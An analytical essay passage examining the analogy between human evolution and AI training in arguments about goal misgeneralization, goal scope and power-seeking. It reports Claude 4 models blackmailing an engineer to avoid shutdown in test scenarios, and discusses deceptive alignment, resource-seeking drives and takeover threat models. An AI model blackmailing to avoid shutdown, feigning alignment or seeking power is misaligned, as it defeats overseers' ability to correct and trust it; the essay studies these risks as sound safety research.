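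It is less clear that the agent had a goal in the sense that Ngo and colleagues define. Langosco and colleagues identify goals from behaviour, by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule that serves no goal. If pursuing a reward explains the path better, but the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on, they count this as goal misgeneralization. The definition worked when they tested it in a small grid. An agent that walked to the old location of its target had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07.

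They admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't show what the network represents, so the key collector may only have been following heuristics. The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce competent behaviour aimed at a correlate of the reward, but it doesn't establish whether anything inside the network meets the paper's three conditions.

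### How much training it takes to tell two goals apart

Langosco and colleagues also studied another game, CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. But when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

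Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level after training only on coins in the rightmost fifth. Both results suggest that a little variety of the right kind in training greatly helps an agent learn the intended goal.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) reran the keys-and-chests task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Standard training produced agents that misgeneralized until the levels with surplus keys made up about 10% of the total. The threshold was similar in a task where a mouse looks for cheese in the corner of a maze. In a third task, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1% of levels was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

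Their explanation uses the share α of training levels that distinguish the two goals, with rewards scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1 per level. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing in levels where the goals agree and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops when performance is within some distance ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, an agent with the wrong goal can therefore pass as fully trained. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Which goal a network actually learns will also depend on which is easier to learn.

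On this account, human evolution is an extreme case. Our ancestors had no reliable contraception and no sperm banks, so almost nothing in their environment separated a desire for sex from a desire for descendants. Natural selection also could not look ahead for situations in which the two would diverge, whereas AI developers can.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that do this automatically. An agent's regret in a level is the highest reward any agent could get there minus the reward this agent gets. Their methods repeatedly select levels with high regret and train the agent on them. If an agent ignores boxes to collect keys, its regret is high in levels with surplus keys, so those levels come up more often. In theory, an agent trained well enough by this standard will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. All the methods they tried worked in the cheese-in-the-corner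 task when only 1% of levels were revealing.

In the harder keys and chests environment, one version of the method did worse than standard training because it estimated the maximum score for each level from the best score an agent had achieved there. When there were few chests, an agent seldom opened many by chance, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short. When the researchers gave the method the true maximum for each level, it worked with every positive share of revealing levels they tested.

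The remedy assumes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state, that developers can train in the situations that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both assumptions hold in a maze, but neither is safe to make for an AI that runs a company. The second also excludes cases where the reward is misspecified.

A system that keeps learning after deployment could in principle correct its mistakes, though perhaps not in time. Humans are still evolving, and natural selection may now favour people who simply want children, but contraception spread far faster than any such change could. Ngo and colleagues cite an artificial example from Shah and others, in which an agent that never stopped training learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it could learn to leave some to regrow.

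### Drives that persist from early training

The August 2022 report also uses evolution to suggest that the order in which a system learns its goals could matter. Ngo expected early training to produce a mixture of goals. Some would be aligned, such as honesty and obedience. Others would concern the supervision process, such as giving plausible-sounding answers, and others would be useful almost everywhere, such as curiosity or making money. He mentions DeepMind's XLand agents as an early sign of this last kind, because they learned habits that helped across many games, including experimentation and simple tool use.

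Ngo expected the aligned goals to drive most behaviour at first, and less of it once policies understood how their training worked. In a footnote, he raised the possibility that goals learned early remain strong. He compared them to curiosity, sexual desire and territoriality, which evolution ingrained so deeply in our animal ancestors that they still motivate humans and sometimes override our more prosocial motives.

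The footnote could support either side. If early goals persist and are mostly aligned, as Ngo expected, their persistence would work against the shift towards misaligned goals that he predicts in the same passage. The evolutionary evidence is also weak. Sexual desire has continued to help people reproduce, so natural selection would probably have preserved it no matter how recently it had appeared. A drive that stayed strong long after it had stopped helping people have children would be better evidence, but it would still not show whether gradient descent preserves old goals in a similar way.

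The conference paper has no counterpart to this footnote, but it keeps the idea of a mixture. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy could learn both aligned and misaligned goals, much as people have conflicting psychological drives. With luck, the aligned goals would prevent serious harm. They doubt this would be reliable, and give the example of a policy that values both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that it considers honest and we do not. People can also be both greedy and honest, but few can search through as many schemes as a very capable AI might.

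### Natural selection acts on genomes

Critics of the analogy often object that natural selection acted on human wants only indirectly, by changing the frequency of genes. Genes help to build a brain that can learn, along with circuits that make some experiences pleasant and others painful, and a person's wants then develop over years of experience. The genome is tiny compared with the brain, and it has no direct access to what that brain will learn. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that hold a network's knowledge and habits.

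In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a different mapping in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write to train an agent, learning within a lifetime to the training itself, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained agent. In this mapping, the engineers replace natural selection.

Byrnes mainly disputed the forecast that people will build AGI by running an automated search that does most of the design work. In this forecast, the search finds an intelligent algorithm that its makers do not understand, and the algorithm then works without further help from the search. Byrnes thought it more likely that people would design a learning algorithm themselves, and that the AGI would need to keep learning in order to think, as humans do. Ngo and colleagues assume that training ends before deployment,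 and note that this was already common practice.

Byrnes says that there are very difficult inner alignment problems whichever way AGI arrives, but his mapping changes what the human case illustrates. If natural selection corresponds to the engineers, then our pleasure in sweet things corresponds to a reward function they wrote. That reward function worked well when sweetness meant ripe fruit, and badly after people learned to make fizzy drinks. This looks more like a misspecified reward than a spurious correlation. My earlier classification of the human case holds only if genetic fitness corresponds to the training objective.

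The objective can also be lost in the extra step between genes and wants, and a fair objection is that AI training has no such step. But a similar loss can occur within a single training run. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent using an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic learned to give high values to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the states the critic rated highly, it would have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right, a correlate of reaching the wall, which was itself a correlate of getting the coin.

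Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* criticises a different argument from evolution, which holds that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the training process, as human civilisation outran biological evolution. Someone could accept Pope's criticism and still think that training instils correlates of its objective.

### Whether a system can want what it has no concept of

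A more damaging objection is that our ancestors could not have wanted genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Natural selection can only favour variants that exist, and people with no concept of genetic fitness could not vary in how much they cared about it. They came to care about things that were easy to notice and think about, such as food, pain and the opinion of their neighbours.

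Language models' pretraining data includes a great deal of text about what people want from AI, and the models can describe their developers' aims in some detail. So one plausible reason for evolution's failure does not apply to them.

Ngo and colleagues answer that understanding a goal does not imply adopting it. They say in an endnote that models "do not adopt goals by themselves", since the training algorithm selects them. Similarly, biologists who understand genetic fitness do not start living for it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a hypothetical offer in which the reader would die and something else would then use their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would accept, including people who love their children very much.

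The reply correctly denies that a model will adopt any goal it understands, but the objection needs only the weaker claim that a goal is easier to learn when the model already has the concept. If training favours simple goals, and "do what the developers intended" is already a concept in the network, adopting that goal may take only a small change to the weights. Biologists are a poor test of this because they learned about fitness after their main desires had formed. A language model gets the concept from pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins to shape what it pursues.

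Pretraining also supplies concepts of unwanted goals. A model that understands what its developers intended probably also understands what a hurried reviewer will approve, and where these differ, the reward depends on the reviewer's approval. Ngo made this argument in August 2022, predicting that goals directly about the supervision process would be reinforced more consistently than any others. The objection therefore weakens the parallel with human ancestors, but misspecified rewards remain as much of a problem as before.

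### Learning within a lifetime

If natural selection is a poor match for gradient descent, a child's learning may be a better one. Both use experience to adjust a very large number of connections in a system that is already acting in the world. There is also far more evidence about human learning, because billions of people are learning what to value now and researchers can study them. Humans evolved only once, long ago, under conditions that we have to reconstruct.

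People's values are somewhat more encouraging evidence, because they are usually recognisably related to what people have found rewarding. A woman who grew up with dogs and loved them is unlikely to want a world without dogs, and giving her more power would probably not change that. If AI training works in the same way, a system that was rewarded for helping people might come to care about helping them.

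But people do not learn to want the reward signal either. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure at the cost of a relative's life. They value the relative, and pleasure was only part of how they came to do so. So lifetime learning also instils correlates of what it reinforces. We are glad that people love their families more than their own pleasure, but developers who wanted a model to pursue exactly what they rewarded would be disappointed if it learned a correlate instead.

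The conference paper's example of social approval can also support a more hopeful conclusion. The post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* concedes that natural selection did poorly at making humans care about genetic fitness, but finds it impressive how well it made them care about status, and takes this as good news about alignment. People spend decades on careers that have no ancestral counterpart in order to win prestige by the standards of their own culture. Status is abstract and each culture defines it differently, yet the desire for it survived enormous changes in how people live.

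The human desire for status is encouraging evidence that an optimization process can instil a lasting desire for something abstract. It is weaker evidence that anyone can choose the goal in advance. The only reason to single out status as the target of natural selection is that humans ended up wanting it. If they had ended up wanting something else instead, one could have made the same argument about that.

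*Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that even our higher ideals depended on the details of our history. It describes friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe, and says that curiosity could have taken a different form from the one it has in humans. If that is right, knowing the objective and the environment may not be enough to predict which correlate a system will learn.

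Ngo and colleagues make one fairly specific prediction, that policies will learn to value resources. For most other correlates, there may be little basis for predicting whether a policy will learn to value them. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, using a reward that never distinguished colour from shape. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

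## How goals learned in small settings come to cover large ones

An agent that collects too many keys in a maze is no danger to anyone. Ngo worries about AIs whose unwanted goals cover the whole world or the distant future, since an AI with goals of that size would have good reason to seek power over people. Developers will mostly train AIs on smaller tasks, so he needs some reason to think that a goal can outgrow the setting in which an AI learned it. In "Goals and Agency", the third of the 2020 essays, he argues from human evolution:

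1. Training tasks will be smaller and shorter than many of the tasks people want AIs to do. Training will therefore not directly select for very large or long-term goals.
2. Humans also evolved in a fairly limited environment. Natural selection never significantly favoured people who cared about events several centuries away or on the other side of the world.
3. Some people nevertheless have such aims. They spend their lives trying to change the world through science, business or politics, and some hope to make a difference for centuries or millennia.
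4. So AIs may also come to pursue large goals that nobody trained them to pursue.

The evolution analogy works well as an existence proof, because people have large-scale aims that nothing selected for. It does not show how often such aims arise, and Ngo concludes only that there is reason for concern.

Ngo also suggests how this could happen. An agent frames its goals in the concepts it has, so when a concept expands to cover new circumstances, the goal does too. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the real versions of things it encountered there. He compares this to a person who discovers that they have been living in a simulation and enters a similar real world, where they would probably still want good food and close relationships. Alternatively, an agent that was always rewarded for gathering resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible,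 which isn't tied to any particular scale.

The person who leaves the simulation wants the same dinner in a new place, so their goal has carried over without growing, whereas the agent that wants as many resources as possible will want more whenever more are available. Ngo's argument depends on goals growing, but much of the evidence for it shows only that they carry over.

### Three versions of the comparison

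Ngo and his co-authors put the evolutionary premise in three different ways.

| | The small setting | The large goal | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 essay | A limited ancestral environment | Influence over the whole world, or over later centuries | People often seek worldwide influence, and some think in centuries |
| August 2022 report | Small groups in small territories | The same goals on a global or even interplanetary scale | Modern humans in general |
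| 2023 and 2024 texts | Local peers, whose approval people sought | The approval of many more people, across the world or across generations | People often, when they have the chance |

Ngo made the boldest version of this argument in the August 2022 report. He wrote that modern humans "straightforwardly" extend their goals to the whole globe, because a goal considered in the abstract often has "no natural stopping point". For example, the goal of understanding the world doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Ngo saw little reason to expect an AI's goals to stay limited as it became smarter, though one can imagine an AI that wants new experiences, but not too many, not too novel, and only until a certain date.

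Many human wants, however, have a stopping point. Hungry people stop eating when they are full, and most people who enjoy company do not want an unlimited number of friends. Curiosity and the desire for wealth or fame fit Ngo's description better. The human case therefore suggests that some goals grow and others do not, which leaves open whether an AI's goals would grow.

The later texts use a single desire as their example, the wish for approval, discussed in the previous section as a correlate of genetic fitness. This makes it easier to assess the claim that goals grow in scale. In the 2020 version, it isn't clear that anyone's goal has grown. A woman who works to prevent a disaster in 2300 may be acting on a moral argument she heard at university rather than on an enlarged version of her ancestors' concern for their band. But someone who once wanted his village's admiration and now wants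 the whole country's does seem to have the same goal on a larger scale.

The later texts call such goals broadly scoped. Ngo and colleagues use the term for goals that apply to many kinds of task, long periods, large scales and unfamiliar situations. An endnote to the 2023 text adds further signs of broad scope, such as a goal still applying when the agent could achieve it to an extreme extent, or when the agent has only a small chance of affecting the outcome. A goal can be broad in some of these ways and narrow in others. For example, an AI might follow instructions in any field and any language, yet stop pursuing a task once the conversation ends.

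### Evolving and growing up

By December 2022, Ngo and colleagues had settled on the wording that humans "evolved (and grow up)" seeking the approval of their local peers. The parenthesis adds childhood to evolution as a second counterpart to AI training. Natural selection presumably gave people some general wish to be liked, and each person then learned in childhood whose approval mattered and how to win it. Both processes took place in small settings, evolution in bands of foragers and childhood in a family and a school.

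The addition protects the example from Byrnes's objection that natural selection is a poor match for gradient descent, but it also changes what the example can show. If natural selection is the training, a teenager with a million followers is far outside the training environment, and her wish to please them looks like a goal that has grown. If learning within a lifetime is the training, much of her training took place on social media. She posted a picture, strangers approved of it within minutes, and she became more likely to post another. This is ordinary reinforcement on a large scale, so her goal did not have to grow by itself. Ngo and colleagues use social media engagement as their example of a new strategy for winning approval on a larger scale, and on this second reading it is a poor choice.

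The approval of later generations is a better example. A novelist who hopes people will admire her books in two hundred years will never receive that admiration, so it cannot have reinforced her wish for it. At most, she has enjoyed imagining it or heard her friends praise the ambition.

In an endnote to the conference paper, Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI could have a use for long-term goals even if it runs only for a limited time. They compare training to a single human lifetime, noting that humans "train" for only a few decades, yet some pursue aims that will take centuries or millennia, often by handing the work on to new generations. An AI could similarly reason about what will happen after it stops running, and might launch new copies of itself to continue the work. It would have one advantage over humans, because its copies would start out with the same goals, whereas children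 often abandon their parents' projects.

The endnote gives good reason to doubt that the length of training limits how far ahead the resulting goals extend. It is less convincing as an example of small goals growing into large ones. People who plan for centuries have usually learned to do so from others, since religions, royal families and nations all teach children to think about posterity. In such cases the goal was already large when the child learned it.

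Language models could acquire large goals in the same way, because the text they learn from describes many very ambitious people. Ngo and colleagues allow for this in the 2023 text, where they expect broadly scoped goals to arise mostly when policies generalize beyond their fine-tuning data, but not necessarily beyond their pretraining data.

### The case of the ten coffees

Ngo gave one of the best arguments against this account in the comments on the 2020 essay. A reader had asked about two well-known thought experiments, which the reader took to show that even a modest goal gives an AI reason to seek power. In one, an AI whose goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into a computer. In the other, an AI managing a paperclip factory turns the Earth into paperclips.

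Ngo answered that the examples leave out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it solves a maths problem, and during training all it can do is think. It might learn the goal of solving maths problems by any means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Both goals would earn the same reward in training, but only the first would give the AI a reason to seize other people's computers.

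Ngo then described someone who wants a coffee and could raise the chance of getting at least one by 1% by ordering ten. They might decide against it to save money, but even if money didn't matter, they might never consider it, because they want a coffee, not the highest possible probability of having one. Similarly, Ngo said that if he wanted to put a cup on a table and found that he had to bring about world peace first, he would forget about the cup. He thought this was because concepts depend on context and people can tell when the context has changed dramatically, not because he had safe values.

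Ngo concluded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name for what he meant, since that depends on both the goal and how the agent thinks about it. He meant something more like a goal with a mental tag to ignore context. He said some humans have such goals, but he was "pretty uncertain" whether AIs would by default. For a task like managing a specific factory, he found it more natural to expect a goal that stays within reasonable bounds.

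Another reader thought the difference lay in agency. On this view, an AI that proves a theorem by thinking and an AI that first takes over the galaxy have the same goal, but the second considers more plans. Goals would then in effect grow as AIs become better at planning. If Ngo was right, however, even a brilliant planner could leave the galaxy alone because its goal never applied to anything so remote.

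In later versions, Ngo moved away from the coffee drinker's point of view. The August 2022 report lists achieving a goal "with higher probability" as one way of pursuing it on a larger scale, and ordering ten coffees would do that. An endnote to the 2023 text takes up an argument that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2016. Yudkowsky expects more intelligent agents to conform more closely to expected utility theory, and thinks this rules out goals of restricted scope. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to getting a coffee and 0 to not getting one, and cares about nothing else. Its expected utility is then the probability of getting a coffee. If one order gives a probability of 98% and ten orders give 99%, it places ten orders, and it keeps looking for a better plan however high the probability already is.

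The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the agent cares only about whether the coffee arrives. Ngo himself criticises utility theory on the grounds that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to every history in which the agent places a single ordinary order and then waits, and 0 to all others. An agent maximising that function would obey the theory and order one coffee. An agent can therefore conform to expected utility theory without having large-scale goals. To conclude that its goals will be large, one must also show that training produces goals about outcomes alone, with no restriction on how the agent brings them about.

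Commercial pressure is a better reason to doubt that AIs will resemble the coffee drinker. In the 2020 essay, Ngo expects researchers to try to extend AIs' goals to longer periods, because some valuable jobs require it. An AI that ran a company would have to choose plans by their worldwide effects over years or decades. Its owners would be unhappy if it gave up whenever circumstances became unusual.

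### How many people have such aims

None of the three versions gives a figure for how many people have worldwide or centuries-long aims. Few people seem to have such aims governing their whole lives. Most people focus mainly on their work, families and friends, and many who could easily take an interest in the distant future do not. In the comment thread, Ngo says that some people treat all their goals as the coffee drinker treats coffee, and asks why an AI could not do the same.

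It is also easy to overcount the people who have large-scale goals, because people whose actions have large effects may have goals no larger than those of their ancestors. A scientist whose work affects the whole world may mainly want the respect of a dozen colleagues, and a politician may still be trying to impress her father.

If large aims are rare, the human case is weak evidence that a typical AI would have them. Humans share most of their genes and much of their early experience, so the same general process usually seems to produce modest goals. One could reply that most people have modest aims only because they have modest means, and that an AI with greater abilities would be more ambitious. The careers of the very rich and powerful are weak evidence for this, because ambitious people are more likely to become rich and powerful.

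However, even a rare outcome could be serious in AI, because developers copy their models. If one person in a thousand wants to reshape the world, the other 999 can resist, but every copy of a model with that goal starts out sharing it. The risk also grows with the number of separately trained models. As an invented example, if each had a 5% chance of acquiring a dangerous large-scale goal, the chance that at least one of 20 models would acquire one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The models' chances would not really be independent, since developers use similar methods, and testing might catch some of the bad cases. But the example shows why a low rate among humans would not be very reassuring.

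### Reasons that do not depend on evolution

Ngo and colleagues also support the claim with evidence from machine learning. Their main example is that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French after training in English. They take this to suggest that the model had learned some representation of obedience that applied in both languages. By analogy, more advanced models might learn a goal of following instructions that extends to longer tasks, new strategies or more ambitious behaviour.

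The French result is good evidence that a trained disposition can carry over to a setting that fine-tuning did not cover. It isn't evidence that goals extend to larger tasks, since answering a question in French is no bigger a task than answering it in English. In December 2022, Ngo and colleagues called it only "one possible example". They also cited work by Guez and others on planning in neural networks as evidence that models can carry goals over to harder tasks than those in training, which comes a little closer to supporting the argument.

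InstructGPT's disposition to answer questions also spread further than OpenAI intended. The model gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, for example. Shah and others conjectured that this too was a case of a goal generalising in the wrong way.

Another argument is that neural networks and their training methods tend to favour simple solutions. "Follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step". If so, a network would learn the unrestricted goal by default, since each restriction is something extra to represent.

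The coffee example suggests that an unlimited goal need not be simpler than a limited one. The coffee drinker's way of thinking about coffee never extended to extreme cases, so their desire is limited without a list of exceptions. To have an unlimited desire, they would need something extra, the tag for ignoring context. Which goal is simpler depends on how a network represents it, and the length of an English phrase is a poor guide to that.

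Another argument is that training could remove narrow unwanted goals and leave broad ones in place. Suppose one AI wants to acquire as many resources as possible today, and another wants as many as possible over the next century. The AI with the short-term goal misbehaves at once, and its supervisors penalise it. The AI with the long-term goal can keep that goal through deceptive alignment, behaving well now because doing so will help it later. Ngo makes this point in a footnote to the August 2022 report, and the conference paper calls broadly scoped misaligned goals possible "stable attractors". The argument doesn't explain how a broad goal would arise in the first place, and it applies only if the AI understands a good deal about its own training.

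Ngo and colleagues add that AIs may affect the world in ways that feed back into their training. For instance, a policy might change its supervisors' beliefs, which would persist from one training episode to the next. Training could then reward behaviour with larger effects than the developers intended.

Finally, developers may train AIs directly on large tasks, such as running organisations or doing novel scientific research. A goal would then not need to generalise very far. The conference paper introduces this possibility with the words "even if policies don't generalize as far beyond their training experience as humans do", so Ngo and his co-authors did not want their case to rest on the human comparison. They concede in an endnote that letting a half-trained AI learn by acting in the real world may be impractical, because the AI could do damage. Developers might instead use records of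 human behaviour, or describe broad tasks in ordinary language.

### Whether good goals would grow too

If goals tend to grow, good goals should grow too, and the French example shows a desirable disposition spreading. Ngo considers this objection in the August 2022 report and treats constraints, such as obedience and honesty, separately from positive goals, such as human wellbeing.

Ngo expects constraints to fail because a more intelligent AI will find more ways around them. He compares this to an adult who can persuade a child to approve of something harmful, such as eating poisonous food. An AI that had learned to obey people might manipulate them into giving it convenient instructions. It would know that people object to this, but Ngo thinks very few of the possible ways to extend "obey humans" rule out every form of manipulation.

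An AI with a positive goal, such as human wellbeing, but no commitment to obedience would have no reason to let people correct its idea of wellbeing. So its developers would have to get the goal right before the AI could resist correction, even though people disagree about what to aim for.

The reply about constraints assumes that the AI already has some other goal that gives it a reason to look for loopholes. An AI that mainly wanted to do what people meant would have no such reason. So the objection has some force against Ngo's claim that growth favours misaligned goals, though less if training leaves the AI with a mixture of goals, as he expects.

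### How far trained dispositions spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe this misalignment as broad but uneven, varying from one evaluation question to another.

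Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to try to teach a model the narrow task without making it less aligned elsewhere. They found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. They also found that fine-tuning changed the models' internal activity in moderately to highly similar ways on the training and evaluation prompts, which suggests that narrow training had altered something the models use in many situations.

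Zhang and colleagues could partly predict this unevenness. They recorded a model's internal response to a question before the narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. How far a disposition spreads therefore seems to depend partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning. That fits the idea that goals depend on a model's existing concepts, although a tendency to give bad answers need not be a goal as Ngo and his co-authors define the term.

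Good behaviour has sometimes spread much less than InstructGPT's obedience, which carried over to French. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this largely to the models' training in harmless behaviour, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training worked well enough for chatting but did not carry over reliably to situations where a model could send emails or run programs.

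Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways to reduce the misbehaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

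A very different set of examples did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model faced no temptation and used no tools in the examples, yet training on them improved its conduct in situations where it did. The training also produced the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

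These results count against any simple rule about how far dispositions spread. Training on nearly the same situation had little effect when it showed only the right action, while training on a distant situation had a large effect when it taught the reasons. This gives some support to Ngo's idea that a goal extends as far as the concepts behind it. It also suggests that developers can use the same mechanism to spread the goals they want.

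Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about current practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of a single experiment, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures in Anthropic's own models.

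All of this evidence concerns whether dispositions carry over from one kind of situation to another. The experiments do not test whether a model that learned a goal on small tasks would pursue a larger version of it when given more time, money or computing power. Researchers could test this by training a model to gather resources in short tasks where a modest amount is enough, then giving it a much longer task with far more resources available and seeing whether it stops at the amount it needs.

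In the argument from evolution, Ngo asks whether a goal will broaden in new situations or keep its old scope. The work on Claude also suggests a third possibility, that a model may fall back on something it learned earlier. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations Claude's safety training did not cover, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In one test, it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about situations like those in the tests.

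## What evolution suggests about agency, power and intelligence

An AI can threaten humanity only if it gains power, however large its goals are. In the 2020 essays, Ngo separates three ways this could happen. AIs might seek power as a means to some other goal, they might want it for its own sake, or people might give it to them. Most of the debate had been about power as a means. Ngo mostly uses evolution here to explain why humans are weaker evidence for that possibility than they seem, even though they are intelligent, have goals and have taken over the planet.

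### A drive for power

Almost everyone has sought power as a means to something. People save money before they know what they will spend it on, and it is easy to imagine a more intelligent being doing the same but better. Ngo thinks this is why instrumental convergence seems so intuitive. But evolution also gave people many useful short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself, so he finds it difficult to say how much human power-seeking comes from reasoning about its uses.

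A woman who spends years campaigning to become mayor may have worked out that she can't get a tram line built without holding the office. Or she may like being in charge, and have taken up the tram line because a candidate needs a programme. Her campaign would look much the same either way, but the lesson for AI would differ. If she reasoned her way to wanting the office, another intelligent agent with a project might too. If she inherited a liking for command because it helped her ancestors have children, an AI without such ancestors may not share it.

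How people behave after achieving their aims gives some indication of whether they wanted power only as a means. A mayor who wanted office only to get trams running should be happy to leave once they are running, but many powerful people are notoriously unwilling to leave. That points to a drive for power itself, although a mayor may also want to stay because they have thought of new projects.

An evolved drive for power is worrying in its own right. If natural selection gave humans this drive because power used to correlate with having descendants, training might give an AI a similar drive because power correlates with reward. Ngo and colleagues think this could happen with a drive for resources. They add in an endnote that the overlap between such drives and instrumentally convergent goals is no coincidence, because whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be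 useful in deployment for roughly the same reasons.

An AI that wanted power for its own sake could seek it without a large-scale plan. Ngo noted in 2020 that such an AI could lack many of the six traits of agency, and in his AXRP interview he compared it to people who are intrinsically power-seeking. So the human case is poor evidence that AIs will seek power because they reason that it serves their other goals, but somewhat better evidence that training could make them want it directly.

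### Conquest without a plan

Human history is also only weak evidence that intelligence leads to long-range scheming. Humanity took millennia to take over the world, but nobody had to plan centuries ahead. On Ngo's account, many individuals each expanded their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further.

This makes a single superintelligence with a secret plan a less natural fear, but it offers little reassurance to the second most powerful species. Farmers cleared the gorillas' forests because they wanted land for crops, and the gorillas would have been no worse off if the farmers had been plotting against them.

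Ngo brings up the same history when he discusses large groups of AIs, which he considers the most likely form of superintelligence because a trained model is cheap to copy. If training makes the members compete, the group may be too divided to pursue a common plan, but each member will have learned to seek influence to beat the others. Unlike gorillas, people could at least notice a gradual loss of control and try to stop it.

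### Power-seeking without the human example

Ngo and colleagues don't repeat either caution in the main text of the conference paper. They base their argument for power-seeking on the instrumental convergence thesis rather than on human ambition, so the existence of an evolved drive for power does not undermine it.

Their main theoretical support is a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and others, who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of possible reward functions. In an invented example, an agent can turn left, to a single outcome, or right, to a junction that leads to any one of three others. Each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1. The best outcome lies to the right three times out of four, so three-quarters of such agents turn right, even though none of them values the junction itself. The junction is worth 0.75 on average, compared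 with 0.5 for the outcome on the left.

Turner and others proved that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to high-power states. Later papers extended the result to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals.

However, training does not produce goals at random. A reader of the 2020 essays raised the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that arguments of this type show only that most possible agents of a certain kind would behave badly, not that anyone is likely to build such agents. Ngo and colleagues try to supply this missing step with their account of how training produces broadly scoped misaligned goals, so their case for power-seeking depends on that account.

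"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" also cites experiments. Alexander Pan and others found in 2023 that, in text-based social games, language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. Ethan Perez and others found in 2022 that larger models, and models trained with more reinforcement learning, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals.

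These models learned to write from people, who have an evolved drive for resources. A model that expresses a desire for resources may have worked out that they are useful, or it may be writing what a person would write. Imitation alone does not easily explain why the expressed desire increases with reinforcement learning, though the extra training might only have changed which sort of person the model imitates.

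### Understanding the world and changing it

Ngo argues in 2020 that agency consists of capabilities that have to develop during training, and that it "won't arise without selection for it", even in highly intelligent systems. His evidence includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills that seem most complex to people, such as playing chess, are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. He suggests that an AI that does scientific research might therefore be easier to build than one with goals and desires, which are more deeply ingrained in people.

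Understanding the world and changing it seem to us closely linked. Ngo attributes this to natural selection, which favoured those of our ancestors who could act to improve their situation. Noticing which berries made people ill helped them only if they stopped eating those berries. An AI that learns mainly by answering questions isn't under the same pressure to act on what it knows, so it might understand a great deal without trying to do much.

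In a March 2022 AXRP interview, Ngo used the same history to make a hopeful forecast that AIs might overtake humans at useful intellectual work before they overtake them at seeking power. He reasoned that humans have a strong advantage over other species at expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting, but did not evolve to specialise in mathematical research or economics. He expected AIs to be better than humans at everything eventually, so at best there would be a period in which they could help with safety research.

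Yudkowsky had rejected this view when the two men debated it in September 2021. He compared it to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. He thought proving theorems and manipulating people use much the same reasoning, so an AI that became very good at one would be close to being good at the other.

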